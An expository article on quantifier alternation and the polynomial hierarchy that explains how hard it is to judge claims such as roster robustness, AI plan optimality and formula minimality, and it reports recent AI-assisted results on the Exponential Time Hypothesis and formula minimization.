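# Quantifier alternation: judging claims whose flaws have no short proof

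## Certificates, flaws and what a second quantifier changes

Quantifier alternation is a switch between "for every" and "there exists" in a claim. "Every lock in this building has a key on this ring" contains one switch, because it means that for every lock there exists a key that opens it. "White can force a win from here" may contain dozens, because it means that White has a move such that, for every reply, White has a further move, and so on to the end of the game. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, uses the number of switches as one measure of difficulty.

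The measure matters to anyone who must decide whether to accept a claim (the approver). An approver wants evidence that is quick to check or, failing that, a claim that is quick to refute if it is false and someone has found the flaw. A false claim with a single "for every" can usually be refuted quickly in this way, but one with a "there exists" behind the "for every" may not be. To refute the claim that every lock has a key on the ring that opens it, a critic must point to one lock and then show that every key on the ring fails to open it.

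### One quantifier

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than n^k, where n is the input length and k is a constant. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. A certificate for a statement is a string of polynomial length that lets a polynomial-time checker confirm the statement. NP is the class of problems in which every true instance has a certificate and the checker accepts no string for a false instance.

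Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a trip with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the map data can add up the distances, so the route is a certificate for the claim "there is a round trip of at most 855,597". The claim that no shorter trip exists is different because it has a "for every" in it: every round trip has at least that length. By June 2003 researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528. They closed the remaining gap of 69 units in May 2004, proving that no trip was shorter than Helsgaun's, after a computation that would have taken about 85 years on a single machine.

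The claim "Every round trip has at least that length" belongs to coNP, the class in which false claims have certificates. If it had been false, a single shorter route would have refuted it, and checking that route would have taken seconds.

"This program is right on every input" has the same form, provided that the program runs in polynomial time and that a checker can quickly tell a right output from a wrong one. If a sorting program has a bug, there is some list that it fails to sort, and that list is a short witness to the flaw. Finding the list may take years of testing, but anyone who has it can give it to the approver, who only needs to run the program once and check the output.

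### A "there exists" behind the "for every"

Now take a claim of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y together pass some quick test". Here is a very small one, in which each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true):

For all x1, x2 there is a y with (x1 or y) and (x2 or not y).

If x1 and x2 are both 1, any y works. If only x1 is 1, y = 0 works, and if only x2 is 1, y = 1 works. If x1 and x2 are both 0, the first bracket requires y = 1 and the second requires y = 0, so no y works and the claim is false.

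The flaw, x = 00, is two bits long, but a critic who names it has not yet shown that it is a flaw. To confirm that, the approver must rule out every y, which here means trying two values. If y had 60 bits, there would be 2^60 values to try, which would take about 36 years at a billion trials a second. The sorting program avoids this problem because it fixes its own answer to each input, so the approver has nothing to search.

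The bad x is always short, since x ranges over strings of polynomial length, but a short proof that it is bad may be missing. The little formula has such a proof, because two brackets reduce to "y" and "not y", which contradict each other and would still do so with 59 more variables. Many real claims also have flaws with short proofs, but no known method supplies one for every bad x of every claim of this form.

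The figure of 36 years also assumes that the search blindly tries every y. Suppose the test on y is a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most three variables or their negations. Deciding whether some assignment meets all the conditions is the problem 3-SAT. Monien and Speckenmeyer published an algorithm in 1985 that solves it in time proportional to 1.618^n for n variables, times the length of the formula, as Cook notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). For 60 variables, that is about 3.5 trillion branches, or roughly an hour at a billion a second. For 120 variables, it is more than 300 million years. Better algorithms have raised the number of variables at which the search becomes impractical, but so far they have not removed that limit.

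Π2 is the class of claims of the form "for every x there is a y that passes the test", where x and y have polynomial length and the test runs in polynomial time. Σ2 is the class of claims of the form "there is an x such that every y passes the test", with the same limits. Negating a Π2 claim gives a Σ2 claim, and vice versa. A flaw in a Π2 claim is an x for which every y fails the test, so confirming the flaw requires establishing a claim about every y.

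| Class | Form of the claim | What shows a true claim true | What shows a false claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP | there is a y | the y | a proof that every y fails |
| coNP | for every x | a proof that every x passes | the bad x |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that for every y | the x, and a proof that no y spoils it | a spoiling y for each x |
| Π2 | for every x there is a y | a good y for each x | the bad x, and a proof that no y answers it |

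Only the y in the NP row and the bad x in the coNP row are certain to be short. No one has ruled out that, in the worst case, a "proof that every y fails" must be exponentially long, and the same goes for a table with a y for each x.

Σ2 and Π2 form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains all claims with a fixed number of alternations over strings of polynomial length. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, lies beyond the hierarchy as far as anyone knows. PSPACE is also the class of claims with polynomially many alternations.

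### Which separations have proofs

Each class in the following list contains the one before it: P, NP, Σ2, the whole polynomial hierarchy, PSPACE, and EXPTIME, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial. Theorists have proved that P ≠ EXPTIME, so at least one class in the list must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved this for any particular step.

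Most complexity theorists believe three unproven conjectures. The first is that P ≠ NP (some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly), the second is that NP ≠ coNP (some true "for every" claims have no certificates), and the third is that the hierarchy does not collapse (each added alternation yields problems outside the level below). Each conjecture implies the ones before it, because the whole hierarchy would collapse to P if P = NP and to NP if NP = coNP.

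NP ≠ coNP is the conjecture that matters most to the approver, because flaws in Π2 claims always have short witnesses exactly when NP = coNP. Suppose NP = coNP. Then "no y works for this x" has a certificate whenever it is true, and the critic can hand over the bad x with its certificate. Conversely, suppose every such flaw has a short witness. Take any formula F and the claim "for every x there is a y that satisfies F", where F does not depend on x. This claim is false exactly when F has no satisfying assignment, so every unsatisfiable formula would have a certificate. *The Cook-Levin theorem* (Balbach, 2025) gives a machine-checked proof that satisfiability is NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP can be translated in polynomial time into a question about whether a formula is satisfiable. Certificates for unsatisfiable formulas would therefore serve for all of coNP, and the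 two classes would be equal.

Bill Gasarch gave his reasons for believing one such conjecture, P ≠ NP, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for satisfiability, but he does not count this as mathematical evidence. He gives more weight to the fact that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy, though he grants that this is not proof either. He had drafted the list about two years earlier and published it the week after a well-known related conjecture had apparently turned out to be false.

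### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

That neighbour is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. P ≠ NP implies only that 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm. ETH is the stronger conjecture that the time must grow exponentially. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it precisely as the conjecture that there is a constant c > 0 such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn), up to a factor polynomial in the length of the formula. To refute ETH, one must show that for every c > 0 some deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT within that time.

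On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had done so. OpenAI's algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula, for any fixed limit on the number of variables per condition. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time is a polynomial factor times

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))).

The fraction log log n / √(log n) tends to zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any constant c > 0. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a bound of the same form. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments line by line. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound, still enough to refute ETH.

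Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, are helping to organize an independent review, they told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard. They have been slow to give a verdict. Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, reported on 7 November that volunteers had replayed both Lean proofs under independent checkers. Neither company had formalized the step from its own model of a computer to a standard one, and outside researchers filled that gap between 2 and 5 November. The reviewers still had to agree that the formal definitions match the textbook hypothesis, and to check OpenAI's sharper bound. Impagliazzo told *Science*, "As far as I'm concerned, this is not 100% certain". In early December, Eurasia Review reported that the review was still in progress and warned that taking part did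 not amount to certifying the result.

The refutation looks solid even without a verdict. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since posted their own 18-page argument, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass credit the main ideas to themselves and acknowledge extensive help from ChatGPT. Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote about it in October, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. It would be surprising if two machine-checked proofs and a separate elementary one shared an error.

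### What a faster 3-SAT algorithm changes

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set among the problems that immediately inherit subexponential algorithms. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) adds the problem of turning a graph into separate, fully connected groups by changing at most k links, for which ETH had ruled out time of the form 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial. Hundreds of published lower bounds also lose their support. An approver should now treat a claim that some task is hard "assuming ETH" as unproved rather than false. Many such bounds may survive in a looser form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rebuild them on the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict this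 hypothesis.

Proofs of unsatisfiability get shorter too. When a correct deterministic algorithm runs on an unsatisfiable formula, the full transcript of its steps ends in "unsatisfiable", and anyone who accepts that the algorithm is correct can check the transcript by following the steps. The transcript is about as long as the running time. For the 1985 algorithm, its length grows like 1.618^n, while the new bound gives a length of 2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n))). So a critic who holds a bad x can in principle confirm that it is bad with a shorter document than before.

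The document is still impractically long. If we optimistically take the hidden constant in the exponent to be 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction equals 4/4 at n = 65,536, and the bound is no better than trying all 2^n assignments. At n = 2^256, a number with 78 digits, the exponent is n/2. The true constants are much larger, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* estimates that no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. The bound therefore doesn't change the case with 60 bits of y.

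The transcript's length grows faster than any polynomial, so the transcript is not a certificate. Refuting ETH has no bearing on whether NP = coNP, and flaws in Π2 claims are no more certain to have short witnesses than they were before October.

The speed-up doesn't carry over to all of NP either. Fortnow points out that Subset Sum and the travelling salesman problem gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Even a modest increase can cancel the gain. If a test on n bits becomes a formula with n · log n variables, the new exponent is about n · √(log n) · log log n, which is larger than the exponent of n for plain trial and error. This will often happen when an approver's test on y is an ordinary program, since the translation typically adds variables for the program's intermediate steps.

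On 23 November both companies claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP about the size of the arithmetic circuits that compute certain polynomials. One such polynomial has a term for every possible round trip on a map. A program can look for one affordable trip without computing this polynomial, so P versus NP stays open even if the proofs hold. The proofs did shift some expectations. In early October Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI had just released brought P versus NP closer to being settled. After the November proofs Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far away, as reported in Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. In early December P versus NP was still open, and so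 were the stronger conjectures that NP ≠ coNP and that the hierarchy does not collapse, since a proof of either would also prove P ≠ NP.

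## Writing out an approval question and counting its quantifiers

An approver rarely receives a claim with its quantifiers written out. A hospital manager says "the roster can cope with three absences", or a company says its AI agent "found the shortest safe plan", and the approver has to work out what would make the claim true. The approver can turn such a sentence into a formal claim and find its class in six steps.

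The manager's claim will serve as an example. The hospital has 40 staff and 30 posts to fill on one day. Each person is qualified for some of the posts and can fill one of them, and up to three people may call in sick.

1. Name what is fixed and what ranges. The staff, the posts, the qualifications and the limit of three are fixed. The set of absent people ranges, and so does the reassignment.
2. Write each "for every" and "there exists" in the order in which people make the choices. The absences come first and the manager reacts to them, so the claim is "for every set of at most three absent people there is a reassignment of the others that fills all 30 posts".
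3. Bound the length of each choice. A set of absences takes 40 bits and a reassignment is a list of 30 names, so both have polynomial length.
4. Ask whether the inner check runs in polynomial time. Here the checker goes down the list and confirms that each post has a qualified person who is present, and that no name appears twice.
5. Merge neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind. If the manager made the claim for a whole week, "for every day, for every set of absences" would become one "for every" over pairs of a day and a set.
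6. Count the blocks that remain. A claim with k blocks is in Σk if it starts with "there exists" and in Πk if it starts with "for every", so NP is Σ1 and coNP is Π1. If the number of blocks grows polynomially with the input, the claim is in PSPACE.

The roster claim has two blocks and starts with "for every", which places it in Π2.

Bounding the lengths can take more care than it does here. Erik Saule pointed out that the rostering problem in *The Days On Days Off Scheduling Problem* (2024) is not trivially in NP, and Maximilian von Aspern had to propose a certificate for it. Poss, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with plans that must satisfy linear conditions whatever values some uncertain quantities take. Many of the possible plans and scenarios are too long to write down in polynomial length, so *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* had to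 prove that short certificates exist. One version, in which the planner picks whole numbers and the plan affects which scenarios can occur, is NP-complete if the numbers have a size limit. Without a limit it is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case.

### The roster, with more absences and more rules

The class from the six steps is an upper bound on a claim's difficulty. The claim can be easier if one of its quantifiers ranges over few cases, or if a fast algorithm can replace that quantifier.

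Both happen in the roster. Forty staff with at most three absences give 1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701 absence patterns. For n staff the number grows roughly like n³/6, which is a polynomial, so a list with one reassignment per pattern is a certificate and the claim is in NP. (The 9,880 patterns with exactly three absences are enough, since a reassignment that works without Ann, Bob and Carol also works when only Ann is away.) Fast algorithms exist for matching people to posts one to one, so the approver can check every pattern without the manager's list, which puts the claim in P.

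If ten people can be absent, there are about 1.2 billion patterns of absence, and if the limit grows in proportion to the staff, the number of patterns grows exponentially. The claim is still in P. *Bipartite Complete Matching Vertex Interdiction Problem* (Laroche, Marchetti and colleagues, 2014) shows how to find, in polynomial time, the largest number of absences that a nurse assignment can survive. One simple test for k absences is to pretend that one post needs k extra people, check whether the full staff could still fill everything, and repeat this for each post. If the answer is always yes, no k absences can leave a post unfilled, because that can happen only when some group of posts has fewer than k qualified people to spare. For this hospital, the test takes 30 matchings instead of 1.2 billion.

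Working-hour rules change the problem more. If the roster covers a week, shifts differ in length and each person has a maximum number of hours, filling the roster is a form of bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into containers. Bin packing is NP-hard even if all the sizes are small whole numbers, so the approver no longer has a fast algorithm for the "there exists" part. With at most three absences, the claim is still in NP, because 10,701 weekly rosters, one for each possible set of absences, are a long but polynomial certificate. If the limit on absences grows with the number of staff, the approver has neither a fast algorithm nor a polynomial list of rosters, and the claim goes back to Π2.

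| Rules for reassignment | At most three absences | Limit grows with the staff |
|---|---|---|
| One person per post | P | P |
| Shifts of different lengths, weekly hour limits | NP | Π2 |

Not every extra rule has this effect. Researchers have turned several rostering problems with contractual time rules into network flow problems, which can be solved in polynomial time.

The manager may also get to choose the staff. "There is a list of people to hire such that for every set of absences there is a reassignment" has three blocks of quantifiers, which suggests Σ3. With one person per post, however, a fast check can replace the last two blocks, so the claim is in NP. It probably isn't in any lower class. Bindewald proved in a dissertation that it is NP-hard to choose the cheapest resources that survive any single failure. *Multiple Bipartite Complete Matching Vertex Blocker Problem* (Laroche,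 Marchetti and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is also NP-hard to split an existing staff into teams so that the most fragile team survives as many absences as possible.

### Approval questions about AI systems

| Approval question | Written out | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Does this output pass a fixed, fast test? | the output passes | P |
| Does this code meet its specification on all inputs of up to n bits? | for every input, the code's output meets the specification | coNP |
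| Is this short plan the shortest one in a known world? | every shorter plan misses the goal | coNP |
| Is this the shortest plan that works in every contingency? | for every shorter plan there is a contingency in which it fails | Π2 |
| Can this system withstand an adaptive adversary for polynomially many turns? | for every first attack there is a response such that for every second attack there is a response, and so on | PSPACE |
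| Can it do so with no limit on the number of turns, if the state of play has polynomial size? | the same, with no last turn | up to EXPTIME |

The row about code assumes a fast program and a fast checker, as the sorting example did. It also limits inputs to n bits. Without that limit, "correct on all inputs" is not a coNP claim, and in general no algorithm can decide it.

In the rows about plans, the AI system has already handed over its plan, so the plan is fixed and gets no quantifier. A known world has a single starting state, and every action in it has a single known effect. Suppose a delivery robot proposes a 12-step plan and claims it is the shortest. A critic with an 11-step plan can give it to the approver, who runs it once.

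Now suppose that any of 30 doors may be locked, and the robot must commit to its steps before it finds out which. The critic's 11-step plan refutes the claim only if it works for all 2^30 (about a billion) combinations of locked and unlocked doors. The approver must also know that the robot's own plan works in all of them. That adds another "for every" but no new block, because it merges with the "for every" at the front: for every shorter plan and every contingency c, there is a contingency d such that the robot's plan works in c and the shorter plan fails in d.

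The upper bound in the last row is EXPTIME because a state of n bits has at most 2^n values. An algorithm can list them all, mark those where the system has already lost, and work backwards until it finds no more states to mark. This assumes that both sides can see the whole state.

### When the count is exact

To show that a problem can't be restated with fewer quantifiers, theorists prove that it is complete for its class, as satisfiability is for NP. A Π2-complete problem can't be in NP unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

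A different staffing rule turns the roster into a known example. Suppose that the manager needs a team of t people who can all work with one another, and that some pairs can't. Draw a graph with a dot for each person and a link between each compatible pair. A suitable team is then a clique, a group of t dots that are all linked to each other, and the absences delete dots. Grüne, Johannes and colleagues (2026), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems*, write the adversary's side of this problem as follows (slightly simplified):

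there is a set B of at most Γ dots such that for every set C of dots, if C is a clique of size t, then B and C overlap.

This problem is maximum clique interdiction, where "interdiction" means destroying part of a network to spoil someone else's use of it. Rutenburg proved in 1993 that it is Σ2-complete. The set B is the flaw in the manager's claim, so deciding whether the claim is true is Π2-complete.

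For a long time theorists proved such results one problem at a time. Caprara, Carvalho and colleagues (2014), in *A Study on the Computational Complexity of the Bilevel Knapsack Problem*, did this for three problems in which one player's decision affects how another packs a knapsack. Grüne and Wulf (2023), in *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems*, found a general method and used it on more than 70 problems. The method starts from an NP-complete problem whose usual hardness proof has a certain extra property. They found 25 classical problems that qualify. Adding an adversary who blocks parts of the solution gives a Σ2-complete problem. If the planner also commits to part of the solution before the adversary moves, the problem is Σ3-complete. Grüne and colleagues extended this to any fixed number of levels, and to PSPACE when the number of levels is part of the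 input.

An adversary with a budget can make a problem as hard as an adversary who can do anything. *On the Complexity of Robust Multi-Stage Problems in the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Goerigk, Lendl and Wulf, 2022) explains why with a reduction from the standard Σ3-complete problem, a game on a logical formula. The planner sets some bits, the adversary sets n bits b1, ..., bn freely, then the planner sets the remaining bits and wins if the formula is true. In the new game, the adversary can only force up to n variables to be 0.

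The reduction replaces each bit bi with two variables, one for "bi is true" and one for "bi is false". To choose bi = 1, the adversary knocks out "bi is false". A budget of n is just enough to knock out one variable in each pair, which sets all n bits.

The adversary could cheat by knocking out both variables in a pair, so that bi is neither true nor false and conditions that depend on it fail. But the budget would then run out with some other pair untouched. Goerigk and colleagues therefore add an escape variable s to every condition of the original formula, and add new conditions that let s be true only if some pair is untouched. If the adversary cheats or leaves part of the budget unused, the planner sets s to true and wins. Otherwise, s has to be false and the original conditions apply unchanged.

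They use this game to derive Σ3-completeness for two-stage versions of several problems. In the two-stage travelling salesman problem, for example, the traveller commits to part of the route, an adversary raises a limited number of costs, and the traveller completes the trip. A K-stage problem has K decisions separated by K − 1 adversary moves, which gives 2K − 1 quantifier blocks. They prove Σ(2K−1)-hardness for one such problem, independent set.

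A small change in the adversary's powers can lower the problem's complexity. Goerigk and colleagues show that the two-stage problem drops to NP if the adversary can spread partial cost increases over many items, instead of fully raising the costs of a few, and the uncertainty affects only the costs. With n uncertain costs, n + 1 responses prepared in advance do as well as an unrestricted choice made afterwards, so the planner's first decision and those n + 1 responses form a certificate. When the same kind of uncertainty affects the constraints, the problem can be Σ3-hard again. An approver who matches a claim to a problem in the literature should therefore check that the adversary has the same powers in both.

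Completeness also limits which software can settle a claim. Much industrial planning uses integer programming, in which a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy linear conditions. Grüne and Wulf note that no integer program of polynomial size can express a Σ2-complete problem unless NP = Σ2. So if a vendor says that one run of a standard solver confirmed such a claim, the program was either enormous or left something out.

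### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to swap the quantifiers. "There is a patch for every attack" is a Π2 claim, and "there is one patch for all attacks" is a Σ2 claim that is harder to satisfy. For example, one attack might work only when a server's remote login is on, and another only when it is off. Each attack has a patch, but no single setting stops both. A sign of this mistake is that the evidence pairs each attack with its own patch, but the company will ship only one version of the software.

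As a middle ground, the company can name K patches in advance and later pick whichever one fits. Poss and colleagues compare this arrangement with waiting to choose any response, for plans made of bounded whole numbers. If the scenarios are whole numbers too, the problem is Σ3-complete when the planner can wait and Σ2-complete when the planner must prepare a fixed number K of responses. If the scenarios vary continuously, the problem is still Σ3-complete when the planner can wait, but NP-complete when the K responses are prepared in advance. Committing early makes the claim easier to check but less likely to be true.

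A related error is to infer from "every situation has a good response" that some small program can find those responses. In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom studied universal plans, which pick an action in any situation. They proved that universal plans of polynomial size and running time can't be complete, even in the weakest of three senses, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

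A claim such as "the agent can always get back to a safe state" leaves out something different, the number of steps allowed. Helmert, in *AI Planning*, notes that a planning task with n yes-or-no variables has a solution exactly when it has one of at most 2^n − 1 steps. With 30 variables, that allows for plans of about a billion steps. If the claim comes with a polynomial limit on the steps and the world is known, the plan is a certificate and the claim is in NP. Without the limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete. *Automatic Reductions from PH into STRIPS* (Porco, Machado and Bonet, 2020) encodes problems from the whole polynomial hierarchy in a standard planning language, and the resulting plans can be exponentially long. A polynomial limit does not always bring planning down to NP, as Turner (2002) reports in *Polynomial-Length Planning Spans the Polynomial Hierarchy*.

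Describing the same input differently can also change the class. Caprara and colleagues found that their three knapsack problems became easier with the numbers in unary, where a weight of 1,000 takes 1,000 tally marks instead of four digits. Two of the problems fell from Σ2-complete to P, and the third became NP-complete. This happened because the unary input is longer, which gives an algorithm that is polynomial in the input's length more time to solve the same problem. Similarly, if an AI system's model of the world is a table that lists every state, finding a shortest plan takes polynomial time in the size of the table. If the model is a short program that generates the states, the table may be exponentially larger than the program. When somebody calls a check "polynomial", the approver should ask which input's size they are measuring against.

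Sometimes the inner check is a human judgment instead of a computation. "For every patient's question, the system has an answer that a senior doctor would approve" looks like a Π2 claim, but it depends on what the doctor thinks. Signs of such a check are that nobody can write it down as a procedure, or that two doctors disagree about the same answer. A company can replace the doctor with a written rubric or a trained model, but this changes the claim, and a bad answer can still satisfy the rubric. The alternative is to treat the doctor as an oracle, a black box that answers queries. The quantifier count then holds relative to the oracle, and each query takes a person's time. Theorists usually model the human judge this way in schemes where AI systems debate each other. If a head nurse needed two minutes to judge each of the roster's 10,701 reassignments, the whole list would take about 357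 hours, and many approvers would settle for a random sample.

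## Claims that nothing smaller exists: minimizing circuits and formulas

A chip designer who has simplified a circuit may want to claim that nobody can simplify it further. This is the standard example of a claim with two quantifiers, and theorists were studying it before anyone had defined the polynomial hierarchy.

Here, the size of a formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not" is the number of times variables occur in it, counting repeats. Two formulas are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. The claim "F is as small as possible" means that for every formula G smaller than F, there is an input on which F and G differ, so the claim is in Π2.

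Let F be "(x and y) or (x and z)", which has size 4. The claim that F is as small as possible is false, because "x and (y or z)" is equivalent and has size 3. The approver can confirm the equivalence by comparing the two formulas on all eight inputs. But deciding whether two formulas are equivalent is coNP-complete in general, so a critic can find a smaller equivalent formula and still have no short proof that it is equivalent.

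*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) recounts how this problem led to the hierarchy. In 1972 Albert Meyer and his student Larry Stockmeyer tried to classify MINIMAL, the set of formulas with no shorter equivalent. Neither MINIMAL nor its complement seemed to be in NP. But an NP machine can recognize a formula that is not minimal if it guesses a smaller formula and uses an oracle to check that the two are equivalent. The problems solvable by an NP machine with an oracle for an NP problem formed a new class, and stacking further oracles on top gave the rest of the hierarchy.

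### What theorists have proved

Hardness results for minimization are stronger when proved by many-one reductions than by Turing reductions. A many-one reduction from problem A to problem B turns each instance of A into one instance of B with the same answer. In a Turing reduction, the algorithm for A can combine the answers to many instances of B. With either kind, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, but only a many-one reduction guarantees that a certificate for the instance of B also works as a certificate for the instance of A.

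*Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (Schaefer and Umans, 2008) lists the main results up to that year. The largest gap in the list was the lack of a many-one reduction for general formulas. *Propositional formula minimization is Σ2-complete under many-one reductions* (Jaakkola, 2026) supplies one. A DNF, in the first row below, is an "or" of "and"s, such as "(x and y) or (not x and z)".

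| Given | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a DNF and a number k | Is there an equivalent DNF of size at most k? | Σ2-complete, many-one (Umans, 1998) |
| a formula with d alternating layers of "and" and "or", for a fixed d ≥ 3, and k | Is there an equivalent one with d layers and size at most k? | Σ2-complete, Turing (Buchfuhrer and Umans, 2008) |
| any formula and k | Is there an equivalent formula of size at most k? | Σ2-complete, Turing (Buchfuhrer and Umans, 2008) and many-one (Jaakkola, 2026) |
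| a circuit and k | Is there an equivalent circuit of size at most k? | in Σ2 and coNP-hard; completeness open in 2008 |
| a formula | Is it already as small as possible? | in Π2 and coNP-hard; completeness open in 2008 |

An approver usually faces the question in the last row, where an optimizer submits its own output and claims that nothing smaller exists. In the rows above it, the given formula can be much larger than k, and the hardness proofs use that gap, which is absent in the last row. Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, notes that the Π2-completeness of the last row's question is only conjectured, even for DNFs. This question could be easier than the others, though it is at least as hard as any problem in coNP.

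For DNFs, even the weaker claim that nothing much smaller exists is hard to judge. Umans showed that approximating the size of the smallest equivalent DNF within a factor of about n^(1/4), where n is the size of the given DNF, is Σ2-hard. Dick and Umans (2009), in *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σ2 minimization problems*, raised the exponent to about 1/3 or 1/2 for several variants of the problem. Buchfuhrer and Umans's reduction doesn't show that approximation is hard for general formulas.

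The difficulty of minimization also depends on which connectives are allowed. *Minimization for Generalized Boolean Formulas* considers formulas and circuits with other sets of connectives and shows that, for each set, minimization is either solvable in polynomial time or coNP-hard.

### How the hardness proof works

To prove that minimization is hard, theorists build a formula whose smallest size determines the answer to another hard problem. When the answer is "no", they must show that the formula has no small equivalent, and they have few tools for doing so. Buchfuhrer and Umans found a construction that needs only a very weak lower bound on formula size.

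They start from a Σ2-complete covering problem. The input is a DNF called D, whose variables include x1, ..., xn, and a number k. The question is whether one can choose at most k of the conditions "x1 is false", ..., "xn is false" so that every input satisfies D or one of the chosen conditions. The reduction adds a new variable z and builds the formula

D or [z and (not x1 or not x2 or ... or not xn)].

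When z is 0, only D is left, so any equivalent formula has to compute D. When z is 1, the formula accepts everything that D or any of the conditions covers. If k of the n conditions are enough, we can remove the other n − k from the bracket without changing the function. The smallest equivalent formula should therefore consist of a smallest formula for D, one z, and as many conditions as there are in the smallest cover.

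This construction needs two changes. In the instances that matter, D and the n conditions together cover every input, so "D or z" would be an equivalent formula, and we could learn nothing about k from it. Buchfuhrer and Umans prevent this by changing D so that it is false when all the variables are true. A formula might also use z in several places and mix the two parts. So they replace z with "z1 and z2 and ... and zw" for a large w, which means each use of z adds w to the formula's size. The smallest formula then uses z only once, and the parts around that occurrence have to do the two jobs separately.

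The reduction still needs the size of the smallest copy of D. Buchfuhrer and Umans find it by first querying the minimization oracle on D, so theirs is a Turing reduction.

Jaakkola's proof gets rid of that extra question. It starts from a version of the covering problem with n small formulas of total size b, in which the question is whether some k of them cover every input. Each small formula gets a selection variable with weight W = b + 1, and two control variables get a weight M so large that each can occur only once. Every equivalent formula must contain each selection variable at least twice, apart from those it uses to describe the cover. If the cover part mentions j selection variables, the total size is at least

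2M + (2n + j)W.

If a cover with k formulas exists, there is an equivalent formula of size at most 2M + (2n + k)W + b. The reduction uses this number as its size limit. Nobody knows exactly how much the small formulas contribute to the minimum, but it is at most b, which is less than the size that one selection variable adds. Any formula within the limit therefore has j ≤ k.

Jaakkola credits the proof to an AI model, GPT-Sol-6.1, and used other models to make it more readable. His note, a preprint dated 25 October 2026, settles a question open since at least 1979. It is a few pages long and uses only elementary logic apart from the known hardness of the covering problem, so other theorists should be able to check it quickly.

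Neither proof carries over to circuits. A gate in a circuit can send its output to several others, so the circuit could compute z once, even if that takes many gates, and reuse the result everywhere. The argument about the one place where z occurs would no longer work.

### Starting from the full truth table

So far the approver has received a formula or a circuit, which describes a function succinctly. Suppose the approver instead receives the function's truth table, which lists the output for each of the 2^n inputs. Deciding whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP).

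MCSP is in NP because a small circuit is a certificate that a checker can run on every row of the table in time polynomial in the table's length. "No smaller circuit exists" is therefore a coNP claim, and a single smaller circuit refutes it. The second quantifier is no longer needed because the input lists every case. Lengthening the input this way has the same effect as writing the knapsack weights in tally marks, and it is practical only for small functions. The table for a 20-bit function has about a million rows, but the table for adding two 32-bit numbers has 2^64, or about 18 billion billion.

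Theorists expect MCSP to be intractable but have not managed to show that it is NP-complete. They have done so for several relatives:

- Masek showed in the late 1970s that finding the smallest DNF for a truth table is NP-hard. Allender, Hellerstein and colleagues, in *Minimizing DNF Formulas and AC0 Circuits Given a Truth Table*, gave a much simpler proof.
- Ilango extended this to formulas with any fixed number of layers in *Constant Depth Formula and Partial Function Versions of MCSP are Hard*. His reductions use randomness and take slightly more than polynomial time.
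- For partial functions, where some rows of the table are blank, Ilango showed that the problem is not in P if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard under randomized reductions, without that hypothesis.
- Two groups proved in 2025 that it is NP-hard to compute, from a truth table, how many bits two people must exchange to evaluate the function when each of them holds half of the input. *Lossless Hardness Condensation in Deterministic Communication Complexity* (2026) traces the problem back to Yao's work in 1979.

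Hirahara's result became more important in October 2026, when an apparent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis undermined Ilango's version, which depends on it. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026) relies on the same hypothesis.

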